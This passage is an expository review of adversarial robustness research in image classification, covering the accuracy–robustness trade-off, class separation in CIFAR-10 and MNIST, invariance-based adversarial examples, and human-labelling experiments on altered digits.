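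It is fairer to compare networks of the same design. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network (the numbers give its depth and width). The same design, adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% adversarial accuracy in $\ell_\infty$. At the $\ell_2$ budget, a robust network of this design has 95.16% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary one, although some of that accuracy probably comes from synthetic images that the ordinary network was not trained on. The loss is larger on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and the best robust ResNet-50 in the tables has 64.02%.

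Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The leading scores have since risen by 6.5 points on clean images and 29.7 points under AutoAttack, with the same budget, test images and definition of adversarial accuracy. Better training has therefore removed part of the accuracy loss, so the definition cannot have caused that part.

### How far apart differently labelled images are

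A conflict with clean accuracy requires images of different classes to be within ε of each other, and a ceiling on adversarial accuracy alone requires them to be within 2ε. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked how often images of different classes are this close in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones). For every training image and every test image, they used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label in $\ell_\infty$ distance.

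The last column below is half the smallest training distance, the budget at which two balls of different classes first meet.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Budget at which balls first meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
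| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Every distance between classes exceeds 2ε. On CIFAR-10, the budget would have to rise from 8/255 to about 27/255 before the balls around two images from different classes met, and to about 54/255 before one training image fell inside the ball of another from a different class. The distances also exceed 2ε at the larger budgets that other researchers use, such as 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet result covers only nine broad classes, so it is weak evidence about the full dataset, whose 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog.

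Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few images to get these figures. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and two other nearly identical images have different labels because one is mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy ones. No classifier can be right about both copies of an image that has two different labels, even without an attacker. In SVHN, removing three of 73,257 images solves the problem.

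These distances also determine the lower bound on robust error from the optimal-transport formula of Bhagoji and colleagues. If no two balls of different classes overlap, every pairing has cost 1 and the bound is 0. Yang and colleagues report that Bhagoji and colleagues and, separately, Pydi and Jog found a lower bound of zero on standard datasets at typical budgets. The bound can also rise slowly after the first overlap. With two classes of 5,000 images each, a single overlapping pair raises it to 0.01%.

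### A classifier that is both accurate and robust

Yang and colleagues also construct a classifier that reaches both goals. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that belong to class *i*, and suppose that any two classes are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier computes a scaled distance to each class and predicts the class with the smallest value:

$$f(x)_i = \tfrac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f(x)_i.$$

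An input of class *y* has $f(x)_y = 0$ and a value of at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by at most *r* changes each distance by at most *r*, and therefore each value by at most 1. The value for *y* is then at most 1 and every other value is at least 1, so the prediction can change only if there is an exact tie.

With the CIFAR-10 figures, an image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from the others. After an attack of size 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others. It is still much closer to its own class, so the prediction does not change.

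To show that ordinary networks can represent such a function, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images. These networks reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% on MNIST. Although training on test images would be against the rules in a competition, the results show that a network can score high on both measures on these test sets.

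The construction does not show how to learn the classifier, because it uses the distance to every possible member of a class, including images that were never taken. Separation also does not guarantee that the nearest training image has the right label. A test image of a cat could be 0.25 from the nearest training dog and 0.40 from the nearest training cat, which is consistent with the table.

Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They argue that the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, does not apply, because its classes overlap while real images are separated. Their measurements don't establish this, because a sample from that model can be well separated too. With 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, a sample of 50,000 examples would look better separated than CIFAR-10. Two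 examples with opposite labels differ by random noise in all 10,000 features, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest of these differences, so even the closest pair would be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget. A network could memorise this sample robustly, but on new examples the theorem still limits a classifier with 99% clean accuracy to 19% adversarial accuracy.

In high dimensions, then, the underlying distribution may contain the conflict even when distances within a sample are large. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution unless the dataset's images represent it well.

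### Too few training images

In Yang and colleagues' training runs, most of the robustness disappears between training and test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.51% on test images. Its adversarial accuracy fell by 50 points, from about 93.5% to 43.51%. The network, the budget and the formula were the same in both cases. Both accuracies could therefore be high under this measure on the 50,000 training images, but the network failed to generalize to new ones. An ordinary network's clean accuracy dropped by only 6.19 points, from 100% to 93.81%. These are single runs against ten steps of PGD, a fairly weak attack, but the drop in adversarial accuracy is far too large for either limitation to explain.

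*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why robustness can need more examples than accuracy. It analyses two classes with normally distributed features, one with mean vector θ and the other with −θ. For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 1 or −1 that changes sign with the class, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. A linear classifier that uses the true means as weights has practically 100% clean and adversarial accuracy, so the definition of adversarial accuracy does not create a conflict with clean accuracy here.

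A learner that sees only one labelled example can use that example's features as the weights, with the signs reversed if the example came from the second class. The resulting classifier has clean accuracy above 99.9%, because it adds up 10,000 faint signals, but its adversarial accuracy is close to 0%. The correct class leads by about 10,000 on average. The attacker can reduce that lead by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 20,000 because the weights are mostly noise and average about 4 in size. Averaging ten examples removes enough of the noise to raise adversarial accuracy above 99%.

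*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model, with θ of length √*d* and a standard deviation of at most $d^{1/4}/32$. In this setting, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and for robust generalisation grows roughly as √*d*/log *d*.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs far worse cases, a family of distributions in which a classifier with 100% adversarial accuracy always exists and a single algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The sign of one coordinate always equals the label. The other coordinates place the input at a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and the label may be any function of the corner. If an attacker can overwrite the coordinate that gives the label, a robust classifier must predict the label from the corner alone.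 The labels of the corners in the training data give no information about the labels of the others, and with 30 corner coordinates there are over a billion corners.

On CIFAR-10, extra training images help both clean and adversarial accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes the robustness records of the time to 50 million additional images. RobustBench lists several versions of one large model design, WideResNet-70-16, trained on different data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% adversarial accuracy without extra images, and 91.10% and 65.87% with them. A 2023 entry trained with 50 million synthetic images reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

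Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped helping clean accuracy as the training set grew. Their results seem to conflict with these, but they tested only up to the size of the standard datasets, and these entries use up to a thousand times as much data. The later entries also use better training methods, so the amount of data does not explain the whole rise from 2020 to 2023.

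### Too simple a class of models

Preetum Nakkiran suggested in 2019 that robust classifiers may exist but be more complex than merely accurate ones. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise his main result as an inequality that holds for every linear classifier on a particular problem:

$$(\text{robust error}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

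If γ were 1/2, for instance, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% robust error.

Four equally likely points in the plane show the effect. Class A has points at (0, 0.1) and (20, 0.1), and class B has points at (10, −0.1) and (30, −0.1). The horizontal axis separates the classes, but all four points are 0.1 away from it. Any other straight line that separates them also passes within 0.4 of every point. A linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy therefore has 0% adversarial accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1. The best adversarial accuracy for a linear classifier is 75%, which a vertical line at x = 5 achieves by misclassifying the A point at (20, 0.1). A curved boundary that passes between the points can reach 100% clean and adversarial accuracy, because points of different classes are at least 10 apart.

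Larger networks lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, Yang and colleagues trained a small and a larger network with TRADES set to strongly favor robustness. The small network had 97.54% clean and 93.68% adversarial accuracy, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training. The larger network had 99.59% clean and 98.73% adversarial accuracy, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

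*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes a similar comparison of four CIFAR-10 networks, all trained with a million synthetic images. On RobustBench, the smallest reached 83.53% clean and 56.66% adversarial accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 87.33% and 60.73%, and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.54% and 64.20%. The still deeper WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.4 points of adversarial accuracy and did not improve clean accuracy. By that point, increasing network size alone helped little, but more data still raised both scores.

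### Adversarial training that hurts generalisation

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when every perturbation preserves the true answer and the model class contains a perfect solution. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*. This happens because many functions fit the training data when there are few examples. Adding perturbed copies changes which function the algorithm selects, and the new one can be worse on other inputs.

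Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, a third feature is irrelevant, and the algorithm finds the smallest weights that fit the data. From the single example (1, 0, 0) with $y = 1$, it learns the weights (1, 0, 0). Adding the perturbation (−1, 1, 1) to this example leaves the true value of $y$ unchanged and gives a second example, (0, 1, 1) with $y = 1$. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 0.5, 0.5). The second weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the third has moved away from its true value of 0. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the second has variance 1 and the third variance 10, the mean squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

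Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, robust self-training, adds unlabelled inputs to the training set and uses an ordinary model to label them. The algorithm learns from these inputs how the features vary in general, and the labels keep its predictions close to the ordinary model's. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 without the unlabelled images, clean accuracy was only 83.87% and adversarial accuracy only 41.75%, so the extra images seem essential.

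Other changes to training recover part of the lost clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network cannot depend on any one of them. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% on clean images. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best robust networks remained about seven points below the ordinary one on clean images.

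Wang and colleagues looked for the training images responsible for the loss of clean accuracy. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget and picked out the images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could flip. Weakening the training perturbations for these images to that level improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged. Weakening them for all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness. Adversarial training therefore loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return, which would be impossible if the measure itself fixed the trade-off between the two. However, the experiment used one small network. Wang and colleagues suggest that fully perturbed borderline images make the decision boundary needlessly complicated, but this explanation is more speculative than the finding.

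Mislabelled images could add to the problem. A network that memorises a cat labelled "dog" needs to be wrong only at that one point, but adversarial training makes it predict "dog" throughout a ball around the image. An attacker could then exploit the error by moving a correctly labelled cat into that ball. This cannot happen at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, because every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image with a different label, whether or not that label is correct, and the balls around the two images do not meet. Label noise can still distort the decision boundary farther out. Wrong labels in the test set lower a perfect classifier's clean accuracy as well as its adversarial accuracy, so they cannot explain the difference between the two.

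### The decision boundary as the budget shrinks

Theory now also says how much a small budget can cost if the classes are not separated. Morris and colleagues compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error, allowing any function at all. They consider two classes and measure how far apart the two decision regions are by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

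$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ if the Bayes boundary may have corners}, \qquad C\varepsilon \;\text{ if it is smooth}.$$

The constant *C* depends on the distribution but not on ε. The result requires that inputs occur everywhere and that the difference between the two class densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues show by example that neither rate can improve in general. An earlier result by Morris and Murray had the rate $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is useless for images because with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01 it equals 0.9985, whereas √ε is 0.1.

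The loss of clean accuracy shrinks even faster than the distance. The two classifiers disagree only in a strip along the Bayes boundary, where the classes are almost equally probable and a wrong choice adds little error. If the strip has width *δ*, both its volume and the error added by a wrong choice at its outer edge are roughly proportional to *δ*, so the extra clean error is roughly proportional to *δ*², or to ε² if the boundary is smooth.

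In a one-dimensional example, one class has mean −1 and makes up 80% of inputs, the other has mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. The Bayes boundary is at 0.693. The most robust boundary is at 0.730 for ε = 0.05 and at 0.770 for ε = 0.1, so doubling the budget roughly doubles the shift. Clean error is 11.21% at the Bayes boundary. It rises by only 0.01 percentage points at the smaller budget and by 0.04, about four times as much, at the larger.

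The theorem shows that, under its conditions, any loss of clean accuracy that the definition imposes disappears as the budget goes to zero. It does not give a figure for CIFAR-10, because nobody knows *C* for natural images. Its version for finite data also needs up to about $\varepsilon^{-3d}$ examples in *d* dimensions, which is $10^{30}$ with only ten dimensions and ε = 0.1.

### What the definition can explain

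On the images and labels that Yang and colleagues measured, the definition of adversarial accuracy explains essentially none of the loss in either clean or adversarial accuracy at the usual budgets. It allows a classifier to score 100% on both, apart from a few duplicated or mislabelled images. Direct evidence supports the other explanations. More data and larger networks have raised both accuracies at a fixed budget, and adversarially trained networks already have high accuracy of both kinds on their training images. On CIFAR-10, the amount of data seems to matter most, judging by the 50-point drop from training to test images.

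For the distribution that the images come from, we can only put an upper limit on how much robust error the conflict causes. At a budget of 8/255, a network exists with 73.71% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the definition of adversarial accuracy can account for at most about 26 points of robust error. At the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the limit is about 15 points. Each new record in adversarial accuracy lowers these limits, but they may never reach zero, because people also fail to recognise some CIFAR-10 images after an attack at the usual budget.

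All of these distances are between existing labeled images. An attacker creates new images in the space between them, where an image's true class can change long before the image reaches another one in the dataset.

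## How a robust classifier can miss a real change of class

A classifier that makes the same prediction throughout the ball around an image is wrong wherever the true class changes inside that ball. The earliest work on such errors was *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018 preprint, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019). Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found the errors in networks that had not been trained for robustness, by replacing the visible content of images while keeping the networks' outputs fixed. They did not restrict the changes to a ball.

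### Different images with identical outputs

An ordinary network discards information on the way from the image to the class scores. Many images therefore produce the same scores, and one cannot recover them by running the network backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues built networks that discard nothing, which they call fully invertible RevNets. Such a network *F* turns an image of *d* values into a vector of *d* values from which one can compute the image exactly. The vector has two parts:

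$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n).$$

The first part, $z_s$, holds one logit per class, and these logits alone determine the prediction. The second part, $z_n$, holds everything else about the image.

The attack takes $z_s$ from one image, $x_1$, and $z_n$ from another, $x_2$, and runs the network backwards:

$$x_{met} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The new image has exactly the logits of $x_1$, because those logits were used to construct it. The construction does not determine what the image looks like, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like $x_2$. An image with the content of one class could therefore have the logits of any other class.

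The ImageNet network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50. To check whether invertibility was the cause, Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. They adjusted an image by gradient descent until its 1,000 logits nearly matched those of a different image, and got the same result. Their evidence is a set of sample images, and they don't report how often people would agree on the new class.

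They call $x^*$ an invariance-based adversarial example of *x* if

$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the oracle and *G* can be a hidden layer, the logits or the final class. The distance between *x* and $x^*$ has no limit.

Without a limit on how much an attacker can alter an image, a misclassified image can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting point. Suppose people see a terrier in an altered picture and the network predicts "goose". If the attacker started from a photograph of a terrier, the alteration changed the network's prediction but not the true class. If the original showed a goose, the alteration changed the true class, and the network kept its earlier prediction.

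### Why ordinary training allows it, and a proposed loss

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on $z_n$ alone, the part of the vector that the first one never uses. Its test error on MNIST was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the first classifier, which uses the logits. Each part alone therefore contains enough information to identify nearly every digit.

They blame the cross-entropy loss. It rewards a network for logits that predict the label, and once the logits do so, it gives no reason to use any further evidence. In terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the information an image carries about its label *y* splits in two ways:

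$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

Ordinary training raises only $I(y;z_s)$. The data fix the total, so reducing $I(y;z_n)$ as well would force the information about the class into the logits. The proposed loss, independence cross-entropy, does this with a contest between two networks:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\theta_{nc}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_{\theta_{nc}}(y \mid z_n)\big].$$

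The second classifier, *q*, learns to predict the label from $z_n$. The main network learns to predict it from $z_s$ and to make *q* fail. In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues add a term that encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent.

With this loss, the logits provably carry all the information about the class that remains in the altered images. The proof requires three conditions: $z_n$ contains no information about the class after training, the attacker does not add any to it, and knowing $z_n$ does not make the logits more informative.

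The experiments only partly met the first condition. With the new loss, a classifier trained on $z_n$ still identified 72.3% of MNIST test digits, although swapping $z_n$ between images now changed a digit's style but not its identity. Test error on the logits was almost unchanged, at 0.38%.

Another experiment added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit, and removed it at test time. An invertible network trained with cross-entropy misclassified 57.09% of the test images, and one trained with the new loss misclassified 34.73%. When the clue was a background texture, the error fell from 73.71% to 59.99%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 points compares the new loss with a ResNet trained on cross-entropy, so it also includes the effect of changing the network design. With the same design, the improvement is about 22 points for the pixel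 and 14 for the texture.

### Adding a limit on distance

Tramèr and colleagues keep the idea but restrict it to the final prediction and to perturbations within a budget. For an input *x* that the classifier *f* gets right, an ε-bounded invariance-based adversarial example is an input $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}, \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

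where ⊥ is the garbage label. A 3 blurred into an unreadable smudge therefore does not count, whatever the classifier predicts for it.

They add the limit because, for final predictions, the unbounded definition allows a trivial attack. Given a picture of an 8, an attacker could search the dataset for an image of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 and present it unaltered. One such mistake would serve as an invariance-based adversarial example for every correctly classified 8, so the definition would measure nothing beyond ordinary test error. The original attack could do without a limit because two images rarely share all their logits by accident.

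The limit also separates the two kinds of error by distance. If no perturbation of size ε or less changes the true class, every invariance-based adversarial example must lie farther than ε from the original input. Otherwise, both kinds of error can occur within ε of the same input.

### A constant classifier and two spheres

A classifier that predicts 3 for every input is robust at every 3, because no perturbation changes its prediction, but it misses every redrawing of a 3 as another digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this extreme case to argue for considering invariance alongside accuracy and sensitivity. The constant classifier is easy to detect because its clean accuracy is poor, but their next example is almost perfectly accurate.

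*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a dataset of points in 500 dimensions. The first class lies on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and the second on a sphere of radius 1.3, so a point's length determines its true class. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet when they started from points on the inner sphere, they found misclassified points on the same sphere at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

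Jacobsen and colleagues study a classifier with a known defect. It computes the length of a point from the first 490 coordinates and never uses the other ten:

$$D(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(\|x_{1,\dots,490}\|_2 - b\big).$$

The threshold *b* lies midway between the longest visible length among the inner training points and the shortest among the outer ones. With a large training set, it is about 1.12. The ten hidden coordinates usually contribute about 2% of a point's squared length, so leaving them out has little effect. No inner point has a visible length above 1.12, and fewer than one outer point in $10^{25}$ has a visible length below it.

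Two attacks use the hidden coordinates, and both end on one of the spheres, where the true class is certain. The sensitivity attack starts from an outer point, shrinks the visible coordinates until their length falls just below *b*, then enlarges the hidden ones until the full length is 1.3 again. The invariance attack starts from an inner point, leaves the visible coordinates unchanged, and enlarges the hidden ones until the full length reaches 1.3. For typical points and *b* = 1.12, the lengths are as follows.

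| Point | Visible length | Hidden length | Full length | True class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer point | 1.29 | 0.18 | 1.30 | outer | outer |
| After the sensitivity attack | just below 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.30 | outer | inner |
| Inner point | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.00 | inner | inner |
| After the invariance attack | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.30 | outer | inner |

The sensitivity attack moves the point by about 0.50 and the invariance attack by about 0.70. The sensitivity attack fails from the inner sphere because every point there has a visible length of at most 1, which is below *b*, so the classifier always labels it correctly. The invariance attack fails from the outer sphere because moving a point to the inner sphere also brings its visible length to at most 1, and the prediction correctly changes to "inner".

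All the classifier's errors lie on the part of the outer sphere where the visible length is below *b*. An attacker can reach this region from the outer sphere without changing the true class, or from the inner sphere without changing the prediction. The classifier would score 100% on a test that applied only the sensitivity attack, and only to inner points.

Jacobsen and colleagues built the defect in by hand, but training can produce similar ones. In their 2018 paper, they trained an invertible network to classify points on spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, yet they could move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's prediction. They also cite Gilmer and colleagues' observation that a network can ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and still be almost perfectly accurate.

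### The smallest class-changing perturbation

For an input *x* with true class *y*, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different proper class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

When the two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, every point is 0.3 away from the nearest point of the other class, because the shortest path between the spheres runs along the radius.

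Whether a budget can work depends on how $\varepsilon^*(x)$ compares with the size of harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad\text{whenever } \mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x) \text{ and } \mathcal{O}(x_2) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

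A distance is misaligned if it places even one image closer to an image of another class than to one of its own class. The $\ell_0$ distance, which counts changed pixels, does this with a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Shifting the same 3 sideways by a few pixels changes far more than 20 pixels but leaves it a 3.

Suppose at least 20 pixels must change to turn this 3 into another digit, here a 5. With a budget of 19 pixels, the shifted 3 lies outside the ball, so a classifier can be robust throughout the ball and still misread the shifted 3, which is a sensitivity error. With a budget of 20 or more, the ball contains the 5. A classifier that is robust at the original image must then predict 3 everywhere in the ball, including for the 5, which is an invariance error. Raising the budget far enough to cover the shifted 3 also brings in more images of other digits.

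The same reasoning applies to any input *x* that has some $x_1$ of its own class farther away than the nearest $x_2$ of another class. A budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ leaves $x_1$ unprotected, and a budget above it forces an error at $x_2$. Tramèr and colleagues group a budget of exactly $\varepsilon^*(x)$ with the smaller ones, but strictly it belongs with the larger ones, because the ball includes its edge and $x_2$ lies on that edge.

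Any classifier that is robust at *x* must make the error above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, but it may avoid the error below it. On the spheres, straight-line distance is misaligned, since opposite points on the inner sphere are 2 apart and the outer sphere is only 0.3 away. Yet a classifier that compares a point's full length with 1.15 labels every point on both spheres correctly and is robust at any budget below 0.15. So a good classifier can exist when the distance is misaligned, but robustness within a fixed ball cannot guarantee one.

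### Why nobody can simply choose a better distance

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier could solve digit recognition completely using only ten stored images, one labelled example of each digit. It would give any new image the label of the closest stored example. By the definition of alignment, the new image is closer to the example from its own class than to the other nine, so the label would always be right.

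The converse also has a short proof. Given a classifier *f* that always agrees with the oracle, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if *f* puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, but building it requires having already solved the task.

The nearest-neighbour rule can fail badly with a misaligned distance. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that it fails on the outer sphere, because outer points are generally closer to inner points than to one another. Two random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the radii are 1 and 1.3, two outer points are typically about 1.84 apart, while an outer point and an inner one are about 1.64 apart. An outer point's nearest neighbour is therefore usually an inner point, so the rule usually gives the outer point the wrong label.

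The lemma sets a very high standard, though. Suppose class A is everything below 0 on a line and class B is everything above. Ordinary distance is misaligned even here, because −0.1 is closer to 0.1 than to −5. But any budget below 5 is sound for the input at −5. Avoiding forced errors only requires a budget smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ at each tested input $x$, which is a much weaker condition than full alignment.

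### Invariance far outside the ball

Ordinary networks are already very invariant, and most of the evidence suggests that robust training reduces this invariance far from the original images. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that robust networks rarely give similar logits to images of different classes. They consider it compatible with their own argument, which concerns final predictions within a perturbation budget.

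*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a similar result that Feather and colleagues obtained in 2023. They generated images that matched the activations of a natural image at a chosen layer of a network, then asked people to classify them. Images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Of the remedies they tried, adversarial training made the images most recognisable, though a gap remained.

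*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures how many dimensions are spanned by the inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. The number is about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Part of the drop between ordinary and robust networks may reflect lower confidence, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on test images they classify correctly.

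Robust training does not remove this distant invariance. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that moves an image step by step towards one of another class. Each step leaves out the part that would change the network's loss and adds a small correction to keep the network's confidence high. Starting from a goose, the method produced an image that people see as a Scottish terrier but that an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified as a goose with very high confidence. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, for every pairing of five ImageNet photographs, although some results kept faint traces of the original. These changes are far larger than the budget used in training, so they do not count under the bounded definition.

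### How many inputs are affected

The argument of Tramèr and colleagues concerns one input at a time. How often a given budget forces an error depends on the share of inputs whose class can change within it, $P(\varepsilon^*(x) \le \varepsilon)$, and on how many of those inputs the classifier is robust at. The two groups must overlap if their shares add up to more than 100%, which gives a lower bound:

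$$\text{share of inputs with a forced invariance error} \;\ge\; a_{std}(\varepsilon) + P(\varepsilon^*(x) \le \varepsilon) - 1.$$

If adversarial accuracy is 90% and an allowed perturbation can change the real class of 30% of inputs, at least 20% of inputs have an invariance-based adversarial example. If adversarial accuracy is only 60%, there may be none, although some may still exist. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% adversarial accuracy, so such examples are guaranteed only if a perturbation of 8/255 can change the real class of more than 26.29% of images.

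Neither misalignment nor the lemma gives a value for this share, and distances between dataset images only set an upper limit on $\varepsilon^*(x)$. To find a closer image of another class, researchers must construct candidates and ask people what they see. Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST, which was then the only image dataset with networks robust to large perturbations.

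## What the MNIST experiments found, and why overly robust models pass the usual test

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST images and asked people what they saw, then estimated how many handwritten digits can change class within a given limit on the size of the alteration. The same five researchers had published a first version of the experiment in 2019 (Jacobsen et al.). The networks they compared are from that period, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but the estimate depends only on MNIST images and human readers.

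### Building an image of another class

The algorithm that builds the altered images doesn't use a classifier. Given a test image, say an 8, it takes the training images with other labels and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels (the images are 28 pixels wide), shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These transformations should not change a digit's class. The algorithm then picks the transformed image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. Without this alignment, a 3 drawn slightly to the left would differ from the 8 in many pixels simply because of its position.

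For the $\ell_0$ norm, swapping the 8 for the aligned 3 would change more pixels than necessary. The algorithm therefore marks the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. Often a single cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. A generative network trained on digits scores how plausible each candidate is as an image of its class, so people don't have to inspect them all. On average, this refinement halves the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differ from their originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels.

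For $\ell_\infty$, the budget applies to each pixel separately, so the algorithm moves every pixel towards the target image *t* as far as the budget allows:

$$x^*_i = x_i + \max\big(-\varepsilon,\, \min(\varepsilon,\, t_i - x_i)\big).$$

At a budget of 0.4, a white pixel that is black in the target fades from 1 to 0.6, and a black pixel that is white in the target brightens from 0 to 0.4. This leaves a faint new digit over a dimmed old one. The algorithm also restricts the target's class here. It always turns a 1 into a 7 or a 4, for example, because those images were more convincing.

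One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half unaltered MNIST digits and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

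| Images | Share that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, automated | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $\ell_\infty$ 0.4, handmade | 88% |

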